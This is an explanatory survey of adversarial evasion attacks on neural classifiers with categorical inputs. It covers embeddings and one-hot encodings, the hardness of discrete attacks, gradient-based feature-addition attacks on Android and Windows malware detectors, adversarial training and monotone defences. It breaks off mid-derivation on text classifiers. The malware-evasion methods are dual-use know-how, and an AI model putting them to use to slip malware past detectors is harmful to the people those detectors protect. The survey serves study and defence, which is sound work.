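# Categorical Inputs to Neural Classifiers: Embeddings, One-Hot Indicators and Adversarial Attacks

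## How categories become numbers, and what it means to attack them

Many machine-learning systems make decisions from categories rather than measurements. A payment has a card type and a merchant country, a hospital visit has diagnosis codes, a security log is a series of named events, and a review is a series of words. Each of these is a categorical feature, an input that takes one of a finite set of values with no natural order. These values, such as "debit" or "prepaid", are called category values. An evasion attack changes an input after the system has been trained, causing the system to give a wrong label. For example, a fraudster pays with a different type of card, and the fraud detector lets the payment through.

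*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) traces the first adversarial examples to 2004, when emails were written to evade spam filters. However, *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 70 to 80 per cent of the literature deals with deep networks tested mostly on images. The standard attacks on images change the input in small continuous steps, which is not possible with a categorical feature.

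### Classifiers, losses and gradients

*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) defines a classifier as a function that gives an input $x$ a score $f_y(x)$ for each label $y$ in a fixed list and outputs the label with the highest score. A neural classifier computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The weights are the classifier's parameters, and training sets them.

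Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If the classifier gives a genuine payment a probability of 0.9 for "genuine", that payment contributes 0.11 to the loss; with a probability of 0.1, it contributes 2.30. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number the loss depends on. If the slope for some weight is 3, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. A training step computes the slope for every weight and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

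The same calculation also gives slopes with respect to the input, which image attacks exploit. A pixel's brightness is a number, so an attacker can leave the weights alone, compute how the loss responds to each pixel, and shift every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. The result is still an image, usually one that looks the same to a person. With a card type, the method fails at the last step because a category such as "debit" can't be shifted slightly.

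### From a category to a vector

Neural networks do arithmetic, so a category has to become a number or several numbers before it goes in. The obvious idea is to number the values. Suppose debit, credit and prepaid cards get the codes 1, 2 and 3, and the first layer multiplies the code by a weight $w$. The three cards then contribute $w$, $2w$ and $3w$. Whatever $w$ turns out to be, credit cards sit exactly halfway between the other two, and a model with only this layer cannot rate them the riskiest of the three. Deeper layers can bend the relationship, but they have to undo an order that came from nothing more than how somebody typed the list. Guo and Berkhahn (2016), in *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables*, make the point with colours: if red, blue and yellow are 1, 2 and 3, nobody may conclude that blue is the average of red and yellow. (Decision trees suffer much less from this,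 since they can cut the range of codes into pieces as fine as they like. Guo and Berkhahn gave their tree models the integer codes directly.)

A one-hot vector avoids the false order. It has one position for each category value, with a 1 in the position of the value that is present and 0 everywhere else:

$$\text{debit}=(1,0,0),\qquad \text{credit}=(0,1,0),\qquad \text{prepaid}=(0,0,1).$$

Each entry of a one-hot vector is a presence indicator, a binary variable that records whether a feature takes a given value. Any two different one-hot vectors are the same distance apart, $\sqrt2$, so no pair of values starts out more alike than any other, even though some values might behave similarly. A feature with thousands of values also needs a vector with thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero.

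An embedding is a shorter vector of ordinary real numbers that stands for one category value inside the classifier. The classifier keeps one embedding per value in a table and learns the entries together with its other weights. Take two-dimensional embeddings for the three cards, with made-up numbers, and write them as the columns of a matrix $Q$:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.5 & -1.0\\ 0.9 & 0.4 & 0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

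For a credit card, a program can simply go to the second column and read off $(0.5,\,0.4)$. It can also multiply $Q$ by the one-hot vector $b=(0,1,0)^\top$:

$$Qb \;=\; 0\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.9\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.4\end{pmatrix}+0\begin{pmatrix}-1.0\\0.3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the table $Q$ by a one-hot vector $b$ is the same as looking up a column, because the zeros in $b$ remove every column except the one wanted. Guo and Berkhahn prove in general that an embedding layer is equivalent to a layer of linear neurons on top of the one-hot input. Training can therefore learn $Q$ like any other weight matrix. A training example with a credit card has a non-zero gradient only for the credit column, so the network learns the column for a rare value from few examples. Since $b$ is an input to this layer, we can also take derivatives with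 respect to it. These derivatives, called the indicator gradient, are the starting point for attacks on text classifiers.

Guo and Berkhahn credit the idea of learning vectors for discrete things to earlier work by Geoffrey Hinton on relational data and to the word embeddings of language models. Their contribution was to apply the idea to ordinary tables and show it working in a public competition to predict the daily sales of 1,115 stores of the German chain Rossmann, where their entry came third. They gave each store a vector of 10 numbers. Their network has 1,000 neurons in its first full layer, so a one-hot store feature needs 1,115,000 weights there, whereas the embedding version needs 11,150 for the store vectors and 10,000 to connect them to that layer.

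The gain in accuracy was more modest for the network itself. When the test days came after all the training days, its average percentage error fell from 10.1 with one-hot vectors to 9.3 with embeddings; when test and training days were mixed at random, both gave 7.0. Other methods gained far more from using the network's embeddings. On the later days, the error of a nearest-neighbour predictor dropped from 29.0 to 11.6 per cent, which makes sense because that method relies entirely on distances. When plotted in two dimensions, the embeddings of the German states also resembled the map of Germany, although the network had no geographical data.

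Learned embedding tables like these are still in use. *MultiTab* (2025), a benchmark suite for tabular models, includes a plain multilayer network that replaces integer codes with learned embeddings of 64 to 512 dimensions. RealMLP, the network from *Better by Default* (Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart, 2024), uses one-hot vectors for columns with at most eight values and embeddings for columns with more. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of 11 models on 142 datasets, finds that tree models and conventional networks like RealMLP still lead on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on tables where the test cases come from groups absent in training, such as a new hospital.

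Below that size the leaders are now tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables, often synthetic ones. They take the training rows of a new table as part of their input and predict without further training. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), written about healthcare, describes one-hot vectors and lookup tables as the simpler way for such models to handle diagnosis codes and medication names, and learned embedding layers as the more recent way. Several prominent models use even simpler encodings. *TabOmics* (2026) turns categories into integer codes, rescales them like measurements and gives the model no information about which columns are categorical. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) passes all cells through one shared linear layer and keeps a learned lookup table only for the class labels. Prior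 Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), which ranks first on several of the main benchmarks, also starts from integer codes, but it multiplies each code by 32 learned frequencies and takes sines and cosines of the results, so neighbouring codes can get quite different vectors.

The rule against plain integers applies to a small network that learns everything from one table, but much less to a large one that has been trained on millions of coded columns. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3, the predecessor of TabPFN-3.5, scored 0.7807 with one-hot indicators and 0.7808 with integer codes, a difference far smaller than the spread between runs.

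The choice of encoding changes less for an attacker than one might expect. A categorical feature has finitely many values, so, as Kireev and colleagues observe, any function that turns it into a vector can be written as a matrix with one column per value. The integer coding of the three cards is the single-row matrix $(1\;\;2\;\;3)$. The sines and cosines of TabPFN-3.5 give a matrix with more rows. In either case, the attacker can only choose which column the model receives.

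### Notation for a whole input

Real inputs have many categorical features, and the notation has to keep track of them all. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, use the following, which goes back to an earlier paper, *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*. An input $x$ has $N$ features, and each feature can take $M$ category values. (In practice the number of values differs between features; a single $M$ keeps the formulas short.) For feature $i$ and value $j$,

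- $b_i^j$ is the presence indicator, equal to 1 if feature $i$ has value $j$ and 0 otherwise;
- $e_i^j$ is the embedding of that value, a vector of $D$ real numbers.

The classifier's input is the array of all the products $b_i^j e_i^j$, with $N\times M\times D$ entries. For the credit card, the card feature's three rows are $0\cdot e^1=(0,0)$, $1\cdot e^2=(0.5,0.4)$ and $0\cdot e^3=(0,0)$, and adding them gives $Qb$ again. The array is an inefficient way to store data, but it separates the embeddings, which are fixed in the trained classifier, from the indicators, which are the only part of the input an attacker can change.

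The array can also represent features that have several values or none. In the patient records that Bao and colleagues use, each feature is a hospital visit. A visit can carry several of 4,130 diagnosis codes, so several of its indicators can be 1. A patient with fewer than 200 visits has empty visits at the end, whose indicators are all 0. Each record becomes an array of $200\times4{,}130\times70$ numbers, about 58 million, almost all of them zero.

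### Insertion, deletion and substitution

Write $\hat b$ for the indicators after the attack and $\hat x$ for the resulting input. There are three kinds of change.

- Insertion puts a value into a feature that was empty: all the $b_i^j$ of that feature were 0, and one of them becomes 1.
- Deletion empties a feature: an indicator that was 1 becomes 0.
- Substitution replaces value $j'$ by value $j$: the indicator $b_i^{j'}$ goes from 1 to 0 and $b_i^j$ goes from 0 to 1.

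Whether substitution, insertion or deletion makes sense depends on the data. A payment always has exactly one card type, so only substitution results in a possible payment. A diagnosis code can be missing from a record or appear in one without cause, so insertion and deletion are natural changes to medical records.

A substitution alters one feature but two indicators, so papers can be unclear about the attack budget, the limit on how much the attacker may change. Bao and colleagues describe their budget $\varepsilon$ in words as the maximum number of modified features. Their formula, however, limits the size of $\mathrm{diff}(b,\hat b)$, which *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* defines as the set of positions where the indicators differ. Under that formula, a budget of five would allow only two substitutions, with one change left over. Their experiments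 count features, so the verbal description is the better guide, and from here on $\varepsilon$ counts altered features. Comparing success rates between papers requires checking which count each uses, because allowing five substitutions instead of two makes an enormous difference, as the numbers below show. A budget can also be set in money, which suits fraud better because a new email address and a new credit card do not cost the same.

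### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $y$ be the correct label and $y'$ a wrong one. The attacker looks for the indicators that give the wrong label the highest score while staying within the budget:

$$\max_{\hat b}\; f_{y'}(\hat x)\qquad\text{where}\quad \hat x_{i,j}=\hat b_i^j e_i^j\quad\text{and}\quad \hat b \text{ differs from } b \text{ in at most } \varepsilon \text{ features.}$$

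The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label ("genuine" for a fraudulent payment) and untargeted if any wrong label will do. It succeeds once the wrong label's score exceeds the correct one's, so in practice the attacker can stop well short of the maximum. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose label the attacker changes within the budget.

Lei and colleagues state the problem in an equivalent form that separates the choice of which features to change, a set $S$ of at most $m$, from the choice of their new values. If $F(S)$ is the highest wrong-label score the attacker can reach by changing only features in $S$, the task is to find the set with the largest $F(S)$. Adding features to $S$ never lowers $F(S)$, because the attacker can leave any feature unchanged.

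Neither formula guarantees that the altered input still serves its purpose. A program with a deleted function call may no longer run, and a review with five new words may no longer make sense. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* sets this problem aside, arguing that the rules for a valid input depend on the application and that the search remains combinatorial when they are added.

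### Nothing in between, and too many combinations

Two things make the problem hard. One is the absence of any input between two category values. In the card example, the half-and-half indicators $(0.5,\,0,\,0.5)$ give

$$Qb=0.5\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.9\end{pmatrix}+0.5\begin{pmatrix}-1.0\\0.3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.4\\0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The classifier can compute a score for this vector, but no card corresponds to it. An attacker can still compute the direction in which the score rises fastest from the credit card's embedding, but a short step in that direction does not land on a card either. The nearest alternative, debit, is 0.58 away, and prepaid is 1.50 away. The gradient describes the classifier accurately only near the point where it is computed. Lei and colleagues note that the error of this linear estimate grows with the square of the distance, and that even synonyms can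 have embeddings far apart. The error for prepaid could therefore be more than six times as large as for debit. Gradients remain useful as hints about which substitutions to try. Some methods let the indicators take values between 0 and 1 during the search, which is called relaxation, but they have to return to a real category value at the end.

The other obstacle is the number of combinations. One of Bao and colleagues' datasets consists of network attack reports, each with 20 log entries, and each entry can take any of 1,103 values. Each entry therefore has 1,102 alternatives, so there are $20\times1{,}102=22{,}040$ ways to make a single substitution. For exactly $k$ substitutions, the attacker chooses $k$ of the 20 entries and one of 1,102 alternatives for each, which gives $\binom{20}{k}\times1{,}102^k$ candidates.

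| Entries altered | Candidate inputs | Time at a million evaluations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,040 | 0.02 seconds |
| 2 | about 231 million | 4 minutes |
| 3 | about 1.5 × 10¹² | 18 days |
| 4 | about 7.1 × 10¹⁵ | 226 years |
| 5 | about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 800,000 years |

Bao and colleagues use a budget of five altered entries on this dataset. This allows about a hundred billion times as many candidates as a budget of two, so it is important not to confuse features with indicators.

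Even with many candidates, the problem is easy if each feature adds its own separate amount to the wrong label's score. The attacker can then try all 22,040 single substitutions, note the best one for each entry and carry out the five best. This method is optimal and takes a fraction of a second. Interactions between features make the problem hard. Changing the card type alone might lower a payment's fraud probability from 0.92 to 0.88, and changing the merchant country alone might lower it to 0.90, while changing both lowers it to 0.30 because the detector has learned to associate one particular pairing with fraud. Testing substitutions one at a time does not reveal this effect, and neural networks are good at learning such pairings.

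Lei and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, even for some classifiers whose score is a convex function. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in a large class (called NP) whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the input's size. The proof goes by way of subset sum, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ add up to exactly a target $T$. A small construction shows the link. Let each feature be simply present or absent, with a single indicator $b_i$, and let the wrong label's score be

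$$-\Big(\sum_i a_i b_i-T\Big)^2 .$$

The score is 0 if the numbers for the features that are present add up to $T$, and negative otherwise. If the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 14 and $T = 16$, the best attack switches on the first three features, because 3 + 5 + 8 = 16. A fast method for finding the best indicators on every classifier would therefore also solve subset sum quickly.

Making the score convex (bowl-shaped) does not make the attack easy, because convex functions are easy to minimise but the attacker has to maximise. Adding $\lambda\sum_i(b_i^2-b_i)$ to the score makes it convex for large enough $\lambda$, yet leaves it unchanged on real inputs, since $0^2=0$ and $1^2=1$. This also shows that the score's values between 0 and 1 need not be closely related to its values at 0 and 1, so two classifiers can agree on every possible input and have quite different gradients.

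NP-hardness concerns the worst case and the search for the best change, whereas an attacker needs only a change that flips the label. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that attacking networks built from ReLU units (the most common non-linear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero) is also NP-hard when the attacker's limit is a distance, as it is for images. Image attacks often succeed anyway, so the theorem does not explain why categorical inputs are more awkward to attack. The better explanation is that the fast approximate method for images, a series of small steps along the gradient, has no direct counterpart for categories. The theorem does mean that a categorical attack method will also have to be approximate, and that any guarantee about its quality will need assumptions about the classifier.

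### What the attacker can see, and training against attacks

How well an approximate search works depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Each evaluation of the classifier on a candidate input is a query, and black-box attacks are usually measured by how many queries they need. On the network attack reports, testing each substitution on its own takes 22,040 queries, before the attacker has tried any combinations. If the output includes scores, the attacker can tell when a change helped a little, but if it is only the winning label, most changes seem to do nothing until one of them works. A company testing its own fraud detector has white-box access, though an outsider probably would not, and much of this research is aimed at such testing.

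The most common defence is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked inputs so that it resists them. In the notation above, with $\theta$ for the weights other than the embedding table and $\ell$ for the loss, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta,\,Q}\;\; \text{average over training examples of}\;\Big[\max_{\hat b\ \text{within budget}}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(Q\hat b),\,y\big)\Big].$$

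The inner maximum is an attack, which here raises the loss on the correct label instead of the score of a chosen wrong one. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked examples. Training has to attack every example again on each pass through the data, because the classifier has changed since the last pass. This is practical for images, where a few gradient steps make a serviceable attack. For categories, training has to repeat the hard search for every example. Kireev and colleagues report that a graph search for a single adversarial example took between 1 and 10 seconds on their data. At that rate, attacking 100,000 training examples one at a time would take between 28 hours and nearly 12 days per pass, and training usually needs many passes. A faster, cruder attack reduces the time, but the classifier may then learn to resist only the changes that attack can find.

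## Malware detectors that read present-or-absent features

An Android app requests permissions, contacts web addresses and calls functions of the operating system. A malware detector can list every such item in its training data and record, for each app, which ones are present. Each item is then a categorical feature with two values, present and absent, so a single indicator describes it completely. The app becomes a long row of zeros and ones that enters the network without an embedding table.

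The first layer still does something very like a lookup. If $W$ is its weight matrix and $w_j$ is the column for feature $j$, then

$$Wx=\sum_{j:\,x_j=1} w_j ,$$

so the layer adds up one learned vector for each feature that is present. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace the weakness of these detectors to this sum. An attacker who adds harmless-looking features adds vectors that can cancel the suspicious ones.

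### Adding features to Android apps

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues attacked networks they had trained on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Its 545,333 features come from static analysis, which reads an app's files without running it. Network addresses and the names of app components make up 97 per cent of the features, and most of the addresses occur in only one app. The average app has 48 features, and the average malicious app has 62.

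The networks had one to four hidden layers and two outputs, the probabilities $F_0$ for "benign" and $F_1$ for "malicious". Most reached an accuracy between 94 and 98 per cent, but a detector that labelled every app benign would score 95.7 per cent, so the error rates are more informative. One typical version of the standard network, which had two layers of 200 units each, missed 9.7 per cent of the malware and flagged 1.3 per cent of the benign apps as malicious.

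The attack is white-box and adds one feature at a time:

1. Compute the derivative of $F_0$ with respect to every indicator.
2. Among the absent features that the attacker may add, pick the one with the largest derivative. Give up if that derivative is not positive.
3. Set its indicator to 1. Stop if the label is now "benign" or the budget of 20 additions has run out; otherwise go back to the first step.

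This is a greedy search that uses the indicator gradient to estimate the true gain from adding each feature. One gradient calculation ranks the roughly 234,000 features that Grosse and colleagues allowed the attack to add, whereas testing them one at a time would take 234,000 evaluations per addition. The ranking is only approximate because each indicator jumps from 0 to 1, but recomputing the gradient after each addition limits the error.

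The attacker may add features but never remove them, because malware that loses a permission or a system call may stop working, while adding one usually leaves the existing code unchanged. Grosse and colleagues also restricted the attacker to features declared in the app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions, because changing the code itself would need more care. They did not consider attacks that make a benign app look malicious, because an honest developer would not want an app flagged as malware.

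The budget of 20 was also chosen so that a malicious app of average size could gain 20 features and still have an unremarkable number, since a quarter of the malicious apps have 83 or more. The budget is easy to count because altering one feature here flips exactly one indicator.

The attacks succeeded on 35 to 84 per cent of the malware that each network had previously detected, with 10 to 18 additions on average. Grosse and colleagues found no clear link between the success rate and the shape of the network. For the network with two layers of 10 units, the rate rose from 56 to 84 per cent when the share of malware in its training batches rose from 40 to 50 per cent, so small differences between networks probably mean little. The rates for the standard network were between 63 and 78 per cent, and the conference version, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues,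 2017), gives 63.

The first defences did poorly. Training on manifest features alone raised the attack's success rate to 99 per cent in the worst case, because each remaining feature then carried more weight. Distillation, in which a second network learns from the first one's probabilities instead of the labels, lowered the rate to 38.5 per cent at best but made the detector miss more ordinary malware. Further training on 100 samples altered by the attack lowered one network's rate from 73 to 67 per cent, but training on 250 raised it to 79.

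### Taking small steps and rounding

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, made the attack part of training from the start. Their data are Windows programs, described by 22,761 indicators that each record whether a program uses a particular system function. They kept the add-only rule but dropped the budget. From a program $x$, the attacker can reach any vector in

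$$S(x)=\{\bar x\in\{0,1\}^m:\ \bar x_j=1 \text{ wherever } x_j=1\}.$$

If $x$ has 100 features present, $S(x)$ contains $2^{22{,}661}$ vectors, too many to check one by one. Al-Dujaili and colleagues compare four ways to search the set for a vector with a high loss.

Two of them use relaxation and borrow a standard method from image attacks, which moves every indicator by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$:

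$$x_j\ \leftarrow\ \min\!\Big(1,\max\!\big(0,\;x_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\tfrac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\big)\Big).$$

After $k$ such steps, deterministic rounding turns every value above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, into 1. Random rounding draws a separate threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature, so a value of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3. In both cases the method then switches all the original features back on and keeps the result only if its loss is higher than the unaltered program's.

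The other two methods keep every feature at zero or one throughout. For each feature they compute $(1-2x_j)\,\partial L/\partial x_j$, the estimated gain in loss from flipping its indicator. Bit gradient ascent flips every feature whose estimated gain is at least $\lVert\nabla L\rVert/\sqrt m$, the root-mean-square slope. Bit coordinate ascent flips only the feature with the largest estimated gain. After each step, both methods restore any original features they removed. They return the visited vector with the highest loss.

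### A three-feature example

Take a detector with three features and the malware score

$$s=2x_1-0.5x_2-3x_3 ,$$

where the probability of malware is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A malicious program has only feature 1, so $x=(1,0,0)$. The attacker can add feature 2, feature 3 or both.

| Added | Score | Probability of malware |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 0.88 |
| feature 2 | −1.5 + 3 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| feature 3 | −1 | 0.27 |
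| both | −1.5 | 0.18 |

Adding feature 3 is enough to evade the detector. The slopes of the loss at the starting point are −0.24, 0.06 and 0.36, so the gradient correctly favors adding that feature. After four steps of size 0.1, the relaxed indicators are $(0.6,\,0.4,\,0.4)$, with a score of −0.2 and a malware probability of 0.45, so the detector classifies this point as benign. But rounding at 0.5 gives $(1,0,0)$, the program the attacker started with.

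Random rounding succeeds with probability 0.4, the chance that it adds feature 3. Longer steps also help, since ten steps of 0.1 carry features 2 and 3 all the way to 1. Al-Dujaili and colleagues chose 50 steps of 0.02 because the product is exactly 1, so an indicator that moves the same way at every step covers the full distance between 0 and 1. Both bit-wise methods pick feature 3 immediately.

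Bit coordinate ascent has its own weakness. If the score is instead $4x_1-0.5x_2-3x_3-2$, it is still 2 at the starting point, but removing feature 1 now gives the largest estimated gain. The method removes feature 1, the add-only rule restores it, and the next step makes the same choice, so the search stays at the starting point. Bit gradient ascent removes feature 1 and adds feature 3 in the same step. The add-only rule then restores feature 1 but leaves feature 3 in place.

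### Evasion rates under normal and adversarial training

Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained one network normally and five others on attacked malware, each with a different attack. They left benign programs unaltered. The search for an attacked version of the malware takes only 50 gradient steps, so it can be repeated for every batch. The table gives the percentage of test malware that each network labelled benign. These percentages include malware that the network missed without any attack, unlike the success rates of Grosse and colleagues.

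| Trained against | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Bit gradient | Bit coordinate | Grosse's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (normal training) | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| fixed rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| random rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| bit gradient | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| bit coordinate | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
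| Grosse's method | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Nearly all malware gets past the normally trained network. Adversarial training works well against the attack used in training but unevenly against others. The network trained with fixed rounding lets through 6.4 per cent of malware under the training attack and 99.2 per cent under Grosse's method, so testing with the training attack alone would have been badly misleading. Random rounding gives the best protection overall, though 35 per cent of malware still gets past it under Grosse's method. It also raises the false alarm rate on benign programs from 8.2 to 11.8 per cent, which would be far too high for most people's computers.

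Al-Dujaili and colleagues link the success of random rounding to the variety of malware vectors seen in training. The network trained with it saw about four times as many distinct vectors as the normally trained one. Training with bit coordinate ascent produced no measurable increase, as one would expect if the search often got stuck as in the example. The same fault may explain why the attack succeeds only 41.7 per cent of the time against the normally trained network, while Grosse's method, which also adds one feature at a time, succeeds 99.7 per cent of the time. Because the two output probabilities sum to 1, both methods rank the absent features in the same order, but Grosse's method never considers the present ones.

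### From a feature vector back to a program

The attacks described so far work in feature space, where they change a row of zeros and ones. A real attacker needs a program, and the set of possible programs is called the problem space. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the difference between the two. Extracting features from a program is easy, but there is no general method for turning a feature vector back into a program, because many programs share one vector and some vectors belong to no working program. This problem rarely arises with images, because changing the pixel values changes the image.

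An attack in the problem space has to meet four conditions. The attacker must be able to make the change automatically, the program must still do its job, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any cleaning before classification. The add-only rule guarantees at most the first two. Pierazzi and colleagues accept that the manifest additions in Grosse's attack preserve what the app does, but object that a defender could remove them by looking for permissions the app never uses.

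Changing a program can also add features the attacker didn't intend, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, a new function call needs parameters and perhaps a library, and these can switch on further indicators. Suppose that in the first version of the three-feature detector, feature 3 can't appear without a fourth feature whose weight is 1.5. The score then falls from 2 to 0.5 instead of −1, and the detector still catches the program. Side effects can also help the attacker, and it's usually impossible to predict them.

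Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the same restrictions. They also prove that a feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space one if the attacker can realise every permitted change of the vector in a valid program. Malware rarely meets that condition, so a high evasion rate in feature space suggests that the detector may be vulnerable but doesn't measure how many working programs would evade it. A proof that no feature-space attack exists is more useful, because it also rules out problem-space attacks, provided its restrictions allow everything a real attacker can do. A search that fails to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists in either space.

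### Where these detectors stand now

*REPLICANT* (2026) still describes binary vectors as the dominant approach in Android malware detection. For undefended detectors, newer tests on newer apps give much the same results as the 2016 and 2018 attacks.

Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) won one such test, a competition at a 2025 conference on secure machine learning, and describe it in *DeepTrust*. Competitors trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, with 1,461,078 features, and had to keep false alarms on later benign apps below 1 per cent. The attacker knew the features, could query the detector without limit and saw its scores. The table gives the percentage of malware detected when the attacker may change up to 25, 50 or 100 features. It includes two networks that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained for comparison outside the competition.

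| Detector | No attack | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN's original linear classifier | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| linear classifier with evenly spread weights | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 |
| plain network | 75.4 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| adversarially trained network | 81.4 | 31.4 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| DeepTrust | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 |

DeepTrust passes an app through two adversarially trained networks in turn. If the first is confident that the app is malicious, DeepTrust uses its score. Otherwise, it uses the second network's score if that network classifies the app as malicious or a separate check finds the app unusual. If neither condition is met, it uses the first network's score. This design is meant to force an attacker who has adapted to one network to start adapting to the other without knowing which one produced the score. It clearly helps, but four out of five malicious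 apps still get through with 100 changes.

Another track of the competition altered the apps themselves, with an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. DeepTrust, tested there unofficially, still detected 77.7 per cent, while the original linear classifier fell to 3.8 per cent. Because this attacker also had far less information, the difference between DeepTrust's 19.9 and 77.7 per cent does not cleanly measure the gap between altering features and altering apps. The linear classifier's result shows that real apps can evade a weak detector even when the attacker knows nothing about it.

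### Detectors that no addition can fool

Limiting an attacker to 20 or 100 feature changes does not suit malware well. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that image attacks must be small because a person looks at the result, whereas hardly anybody looks at the contents of a malicious program. A malware author can add as much as he likes as long as the program still runs. They propose limiting the kinds of change instead of the number, and under that approach the add-only rule helps the defender.

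A classifier is monotone if raising an input never lowers its malware score. When an attacker can only add features, indicators can only change from 0 to 1, so a monotone detector's score never falls, and a program it flags stays flagged after any number of additions. This guarantee covers every vector in $S(x)$ without search or adversarial training. Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably reprocessed features.

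The easy way to make a network monotone is to forbid negative weights, but this makes it a much worse detector. In the three-feature detector, it would remove the weights of −0.5 and −3, and with them all evidence that a program is harmless. Herzog and colleagues measured the effect on 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained Grosse's network on the first year, updated it monthly and tested it on the last 30 months, using the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The network scored 37.5 out of 100, and a white-box attacker who could add up to 100 fragments of benign code evaded it every time. (Each fragment can switch on several features, so this limit allows many more changes than Grosse's.) Fragments chosen blindly succeeded about half the time. Forbidding negative weights throughout the network reduced the attacker's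 success to zero, but also lowered the F1 score to 13.1. Forbidding them only in the output layer lowered the score by 20 points and stopped none of the attacks, because added features could still lower the values of the hidden units.

The MalSets detector replaces the sum in the first layer with a maximum. A general-purpose text encoder turns each feature's name into a vector, a small network processes each vector separately, and the detector then takes the largest value in each position across all the vectors. If a suspicious feature contributes 5 in some position and an added harmless one contributes −3, the sum drops to 2 but the maximum stays at 5. Adding features therefore never lowers these values, so only the final layer needs non-negative weights. The text encoder also lets the detector use features it never saw in training, which matters because 85 per cent of the distinct feature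 names in the test period did not occur in the training year.

MalSets scored 38.4, slightly above Grosse's undefended network, and none of the five attacks that Herzog and colleagues tried evaded it. Removing the restriction on the final layer raised the score to 48.1 but also removed the guarantee, and the white-box attack defeated that version 96.5 per cent of the time. The attacks used precomputed effects of the code fragments on the features rather than rebuilt apps, but this makes no difference to the result for a monotone detector. The guarantee assumes that attackers only add features, so it does not cover an attacker who can remove or disguise the suspicious ones without breaking the program. Herzog and colleagues leave that problem open.

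## Text classifiers and the gradient of the one-hot input

A malware feature is either present or absent, so an attacker has one alternative per feature and one derivative to check. A word in a review has thousands of alternatives, and the attacker has to replace the original word with one of them. The classifier also receives each word as an embedding, so the attacker has to backpropagate through the embedding table to get the gradient with respect to the one-hot indicators. Many attacks on text classifiers use this short calculation.

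### Deriving the estimate

Take a single position in a text. Let $b_1,\dots,b_M$ be the presence indicators for the $M$ words of the vocabulary and $e_1,\dots,e_M$ their embeddings. The vector that enters the network at this position is

$$v=\sum_{j=1}^{M} b_j e_j .$$

The rest of the network turns $v$, together with the vectors at the other positions, into a loss $L$. Write $g$ for the gradient of $L$ with respect to $v$. If $b_j$ rises by a small amount $\delta$, the vector $v$ moves by $\delta e_j$, and the loss changes by about $\delta\, e_j\cdot g$. Therefore

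$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j}=e_j\cdot g .$$

Replacing word $a$ by word $c$ switches $b_a$ off and $b_c$ on. If the slopes stayed the same all the way, the loss would change by

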